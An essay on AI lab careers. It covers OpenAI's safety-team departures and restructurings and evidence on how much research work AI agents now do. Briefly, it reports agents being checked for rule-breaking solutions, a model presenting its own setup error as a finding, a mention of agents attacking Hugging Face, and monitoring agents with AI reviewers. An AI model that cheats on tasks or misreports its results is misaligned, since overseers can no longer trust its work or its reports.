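In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, left the company and complained of a lack of support. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Its co-leader Jan Leike, who went to Anthropic, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained at OpenAI, according to former employee Daniel Kokotajlo. He described the departures as individuals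 giving up rather than a coordinated walkout.

The same year, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to another research role, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Mądry had set up the company's Preparedness team to test models for catastrophic risks. In October, Miles Brundage left and OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team's work went to the company's chief economist, but that Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going.

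In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the next closure. The team had promoted OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and its seven employees moved to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". Gizmodo reported that he resigned that July, days before news that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also leaving.

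After Heidecke left, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) noted that this was the second time in under two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) listed other departures, including a former leader of safety teams and the head of ethics.

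In the latest case, the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this. According to both accounts, senior people in different teams are now responsible for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worried that no single team now sees all the risks together, while OpenAI said that all these leaders report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

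Ordinary engineers are hard to follow through these changes because the reporting is mostly about leaders. An engineer who wrote tests for biological risks in June 2026 may have been writing the same tests in August under a different manager. A reorganisation could help, since safety engineers who work alongside the people training a model may find it easier to get a change accepted. But it could also leave them reporting to someone under pressure to release that model. It would be useful to know whether the engineers kept their tasks, their computing power and their ability to delay a launch.

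An engineer who is reassigned can leave, although unvested equity can make that expensive. Former lab employees have found other ways to work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the examples of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both worked on governance or policy at OpenAI, so their careers are only a rough guide to what a research engineer could do.

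Lawfare argued that the 2024 departures were a warning, because people who sincerely believed that AI was extremely dangerous would give up such a good chance to work on the problem only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment. Shlegeris's conversations with people who had left AI companies over a lack of caution suggest a less dramatic explanation for many exits. Most of them found their company unpleasant to work at and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Other commenters answered that about six people had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Both can be true, and either way the company lost people who wanted to make its models safer.

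### Credit that a lab hasn't earned

A safety team can make a lab look more careful than it is. When OpenAI set up Superalignment in 2023, it publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power. According to *New Yorker* reporting relayed by Tech Brew, the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The two figures may not be shares of the same total, because the pledge reportedly covered only the computing power OpenAI had obtained by then, spread over four years. Even so, because the shortfall wasn't public, OpenAI could for a time get credit for work it wasn't fully supporting.

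Carlsmith responded to this problem with a public post explaining how far his endorsement went. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, but that it also has a serious chance of contributing to human extinction or disempowerment. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He doesn't think this rules out working there, because a particular job can do good even inside a harmful organisation. One reader replied that the post read like a full justification for not taking the job.

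Carlsmith wrote all this before he started. Jacob Coxon judged the labs more harshly after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Coxon had seen much more of the labs from the inside than Carlsmith had, but two people's opinions aren't enough to show whether the companies do more good than harm.

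Most research engineers couldn't use Carlsmith's solution. He was already a well-known writer, and he agreed with Anthropic in advance that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. An engineer who builds monitors has a smaller audience and knows more confidential information, but can still correct the impression by telling friends and job applicants what the team actually gets to do.

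## Which parts of the job AI agents now do

The effect of taking a lab job depends on who would otherwise have done the work, and AI agents could do a growing part of it. As of late 2026, agents write most of the code at some labs and can run small experiments from start to finish. On clearly defined problems, the best of them choose experiments more efficiently than experts do. They are worse at judging results, and there is little evidence about how well they work across teams.

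### Writing and optimising code

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The number of lines each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

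Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because an agent may write more of them than a person would for the same purpose. Faster coding also speeds up only part of the job. If an engineer spends half their time on code and agents make that half ten times as fast, 100 hours of work takes 55, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as fast overall, and would be only twice as fast if coding took no time at all.

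Agents are also very good at optimising code when the goal is clear, as on Anthropic's take-home test. On the discarded version about rearranging data on a chip, Claude Opus 4.5 rearranged the whole calculation instead of the data, an optimisation Hume hadn't thought of. This was an excellent answer to the test, but it wouldn't have worked on the real system the problem came from. Somebody has to know a real system's constraints and notice when an agent's solution breaks them.

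In January, Hume wrote that Anthropic's performance engineers still had plenty to do, including tough debugging, systems design, performance analysis, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and making Claude's code simpler and more elegant. The last task exists only because agents write so much of the code. The list is nearly a year old, so agents may have taken over some of this work since.

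### Choosing and running experiments

The best evidence on research judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that separates deciding what to try from writing the code. It set eight research tasks on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. A "Researcher" described experiments in words, and a second agent, the "Coder", wrote the code, ran it on a single GPU and reported the results. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, but the Researcher could be a model or a person, and the Coder wasn't told which. An attempt ended after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total.

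Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. The best attempt became the standard for comparison. If that expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model would count as twice as efficient.

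Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly from task to task. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any single model's figure.

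Agents have become much quicker at reaching the expert's score, but their final scores, regardless of GPU time, have improved more slowly. Relative to the expert's, these final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

TasteVal also gives the Researcher a fast and accurate score to aim for, which researchers at a lab often have to devise themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried these harder versions, and they might have done worse on them too.

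To see whether the models had original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 compare 540 of the models' final solutions with the published literature. None contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, of which 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part. The lack of invention may therefore be due as much to the tasks as to the models. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which is a large part of what labs mean by research taste.

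Agents ran all the experiments in this study, since the Coder implemented both the experts' ideas and the models'. In a separate trial, one Opus 4.8 agent did both jobs about as well as two agents, for about half the cost. It completed about three times as many training runs but was slightly more likely to act on random variation in the scores. All of this work used one GPU at a time, so it is weak evidence about whether agents could keep thousands of chips working together through a pretraining run.

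### Checking results

The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was more than noise. In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert first measured how much scores varied between repeats of the same experiment, then ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

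Skipping this step can waste a lot of work. Suppose that scores from repeats of the same training run have a standard deviation of about one point, and that an agent tries 20 useless changes, once each. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to raise the score by almost two points. If the agent keeps that change, it will design its next experiments around a change that doesn't help.

Epoch AI saw a similar failure when it tested models on its own staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anthropic's engineers also had to distinguish setup errors from limits in a model's ability on Terminal-Bench, where they traced failed attempts to how they had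 configured the containers.

Someone also has to check the agents' work for cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn used another agent to look for solutions that broke the rules, and manually confirmed each one it flagged. The agent flagged none of the final solutions from the leading current models. They credit this partly to prompts and tasks designed to discourage cheating, so a lab with looser instructions might see more.

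### Working across teams

The TasteVal tasks don't require anyone to coordinate with other people or agents. At a lab, though, getting one safety change into a production model can involve many teams. The employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 listed coordination and communication across teams among essential skills.

Agents can also make coordination harder for the people around them. Anthropic reports, in introducing its article *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, that its merges per day grew more than tenfold. Its biggest development bottleneck became source control, the system that tracks and combines code changes. The company spent five months moving to a system it had built itself.

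The tenfold rise doesn't measure how much faster each engineer works, because the company's headcount also grew, to about 5.6 times its end-of-2024 level by September 2026. If merges grew tenfold over roughly the same period, merges per employee grew only 1.8-fold. The rise per engineer was probably larger, since many of the new employees work in sales.

### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

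The most direct evidence about a whole lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

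Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

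Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of progress requires speeding up labour by far more than a factor of two. Better models come from more training compute as well as better methods, so if compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

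Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much labour.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. But self-reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. A tenfold speed-up would also require agents to help with nearly all of an engineer's work. If a tenth of the work got no faster, the overall speed-up could not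 exceed ten times, even if the rest took no time.

Researchers at Anthropic don't describe a fully automated lab. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". The newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, a term that suggests it still needs supervision. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop this acceleration over the next year.

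### Why agents can fail a work test and still help

Epoch AI's results look much less impressive. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the output by the standard it expects of employees (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six models tested, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard.

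The three studies asked different things of the agents and left different amounts of work to people.

| | TasteVal | METR at Anthropic | Epoch AI's work test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' job | Choose experiments for a given problem | Whatever Anthropic's staff used them for | Finish a piece of work alone |
| People's part | Set the problem and the scoring method | Direct the agents, correct them and do the rest | Write the instructions and grade the result |
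| Measure of success | Reaching an expert's score with less GPU time | A faster rise in benchmark scores | Meeting every requirement an employee would have to meet |

An agent can fail Epoch's test every time and still make an engineer much faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours by hand. An agent writes a draft that meets 65% of the requirements, and the engineer takes three hours to find and fix the problems. The agent hasn't automated the job, but the engineer finishes it more than three times as fast. If the problems took nine hours to find and fix, the same draft would save only an hour.

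Clear goals explain some of the remaining difference. TasteVal's tasks have exact scores, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. In Epoch's October test, models also did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that needed judgement. Epoch's staff don't train frontier models, so their tasks are only a rough guide to research engineering.

Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. When a test drops the tasks that models can do, models will tend to fail all the tasks that remain, even as they take over more of the job.

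### Where senior engineers will come from

Experienced engineers should gain the most from agents if the benefit depends on how fast a person can find an agent's mistakes. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that this was already happening. They said senior engineers recognised badly designed code and told the agent how to improve it, while juniors often accepted it uncritically and built "spaghetti code" that someone had to rewrite.

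MATS uses the term "automation paradox" for the idea that better tools may raise the standard people have to meet. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste who could direct agents. In reply to a reader, MATS added that labs still want Iterators, who run experiments within an existing agenda. But the labs admit that AI will largely replace those skills in a few years, so they look for Iterators who also have "extreme research taste" or some of a Connector's ability to start a new agenda.

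TasteVal makes this forecast less certain, because part of research taste may not stay scarce. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.14 times as efficient as the experts, but Opus 5.5 passed them about a year after Opus 4.5 came out. People who want skills that last longer might focus on what TasteVal didn't measure, such as finding a problem worth solving, or on what models still did badly, such as telling a real improvement from noise.

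Today's senior engineers learned to recognise bad code partly by writing and fixing their own. If labs give that work to agents and hire fewer junior engineers, they will eventually have fewer senior ones. No single lab has a strong reason to prevent this, since an engineer it spends years training can leave for a rival. A lab that expects agents to do senior work in a few years has even less reason to train people.

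Agents could also make the job cheaper to learn. A full TasteVal attempt uses $100 of GPU time at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. A junior engineer with an agent to write the code could therefore practice designing and interpreting many more experiments in a year than earlier juniors could. Junior engineers would still need someone to tell them when their conclusions were wrong, and experienced supervisors are already scarce.

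Hiring in 2026 doesn't yet show whether the employers MATS interviewed were right. The labs don't seem to publish how many of their new engineers are junior. SignalFire found that recent graduates made up only 7% of hires at the largest technology companies, but that finding dates from 2025, before the interviews, and ordinary cost-cutting could explain it. Individual openings are mixed evidence, since Anthropic's Discovery team asks for at least six years' experience but OpenAI planned to hire junior researchers through its contest.

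MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, and it suggested revisiting the new forecast in two years. A good test would compare the share of junior engineers among each lab's new hires before and after agents took over most of the coding. It would also have to separate jobs agents do well from jobs they don't, because a general hiring slowdown would affect both.

### What this changes for safety work

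A safety team with more good ideas than engineers to implement them could benefit a great deal from agents. The imaginary team with 12 engineer-months, which had to choose between retraining its model and building three filters, might be able to do both. It would then need enough computing power for the agents and their experiments, and people who could judge whether the results were good enough to use.

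Cotra's simple model can show why computing power matters more as agents do more of the work. Suppose a safety team's output depends equally on labour and computing power for experiments, and the lab doubles the team's share of its computing power from 5% to 10%. If people do all the work, labour stays the same and output rises by about 41%, the square root of two. If agents running on that computing power do nearly all the work, labour doubles too, and so does output. The more work agents do, the more the lab's split of effort between safety and capabilities depends on how it divides its computing power.

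Outsiders know little about that division. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between the two. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

More computing power won't necessarily solve the problem of checking results. Capabilities engineers can often use a benchmark to see whether a change worked, while safety engineers may be looking for failures that nobody has a good test for. Results on the TasteVal tasks with hidden scoring suggest that agents could be less useful for that kind of work. Some safety work has a clear score, such as how often a filter stops known jailbreaks, so agents may speed up work on filters well before they can do much about subtly dishonest advice.

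Labs can also use agents to review other agents' work, as Jaffe and Sherburn did to look for cheating. But if the reviewing agent is no better than the TasteVal models at telling a real improvement from noise, it might approve a safety measure that doesn't work.

If merges per employee have risen by a factor of 1.8, each person has almost twice as many changes to review, unless agents review some of them or some go unreviewed. Because human reviewers have limited time, a lab could review the riskiest changes most carefully, such as those that affect its monitoring or the limits on what agents can access. The lab would still need engineers who understand those systems well enough to spot a dangerous change, even if they no longer write much of the code.
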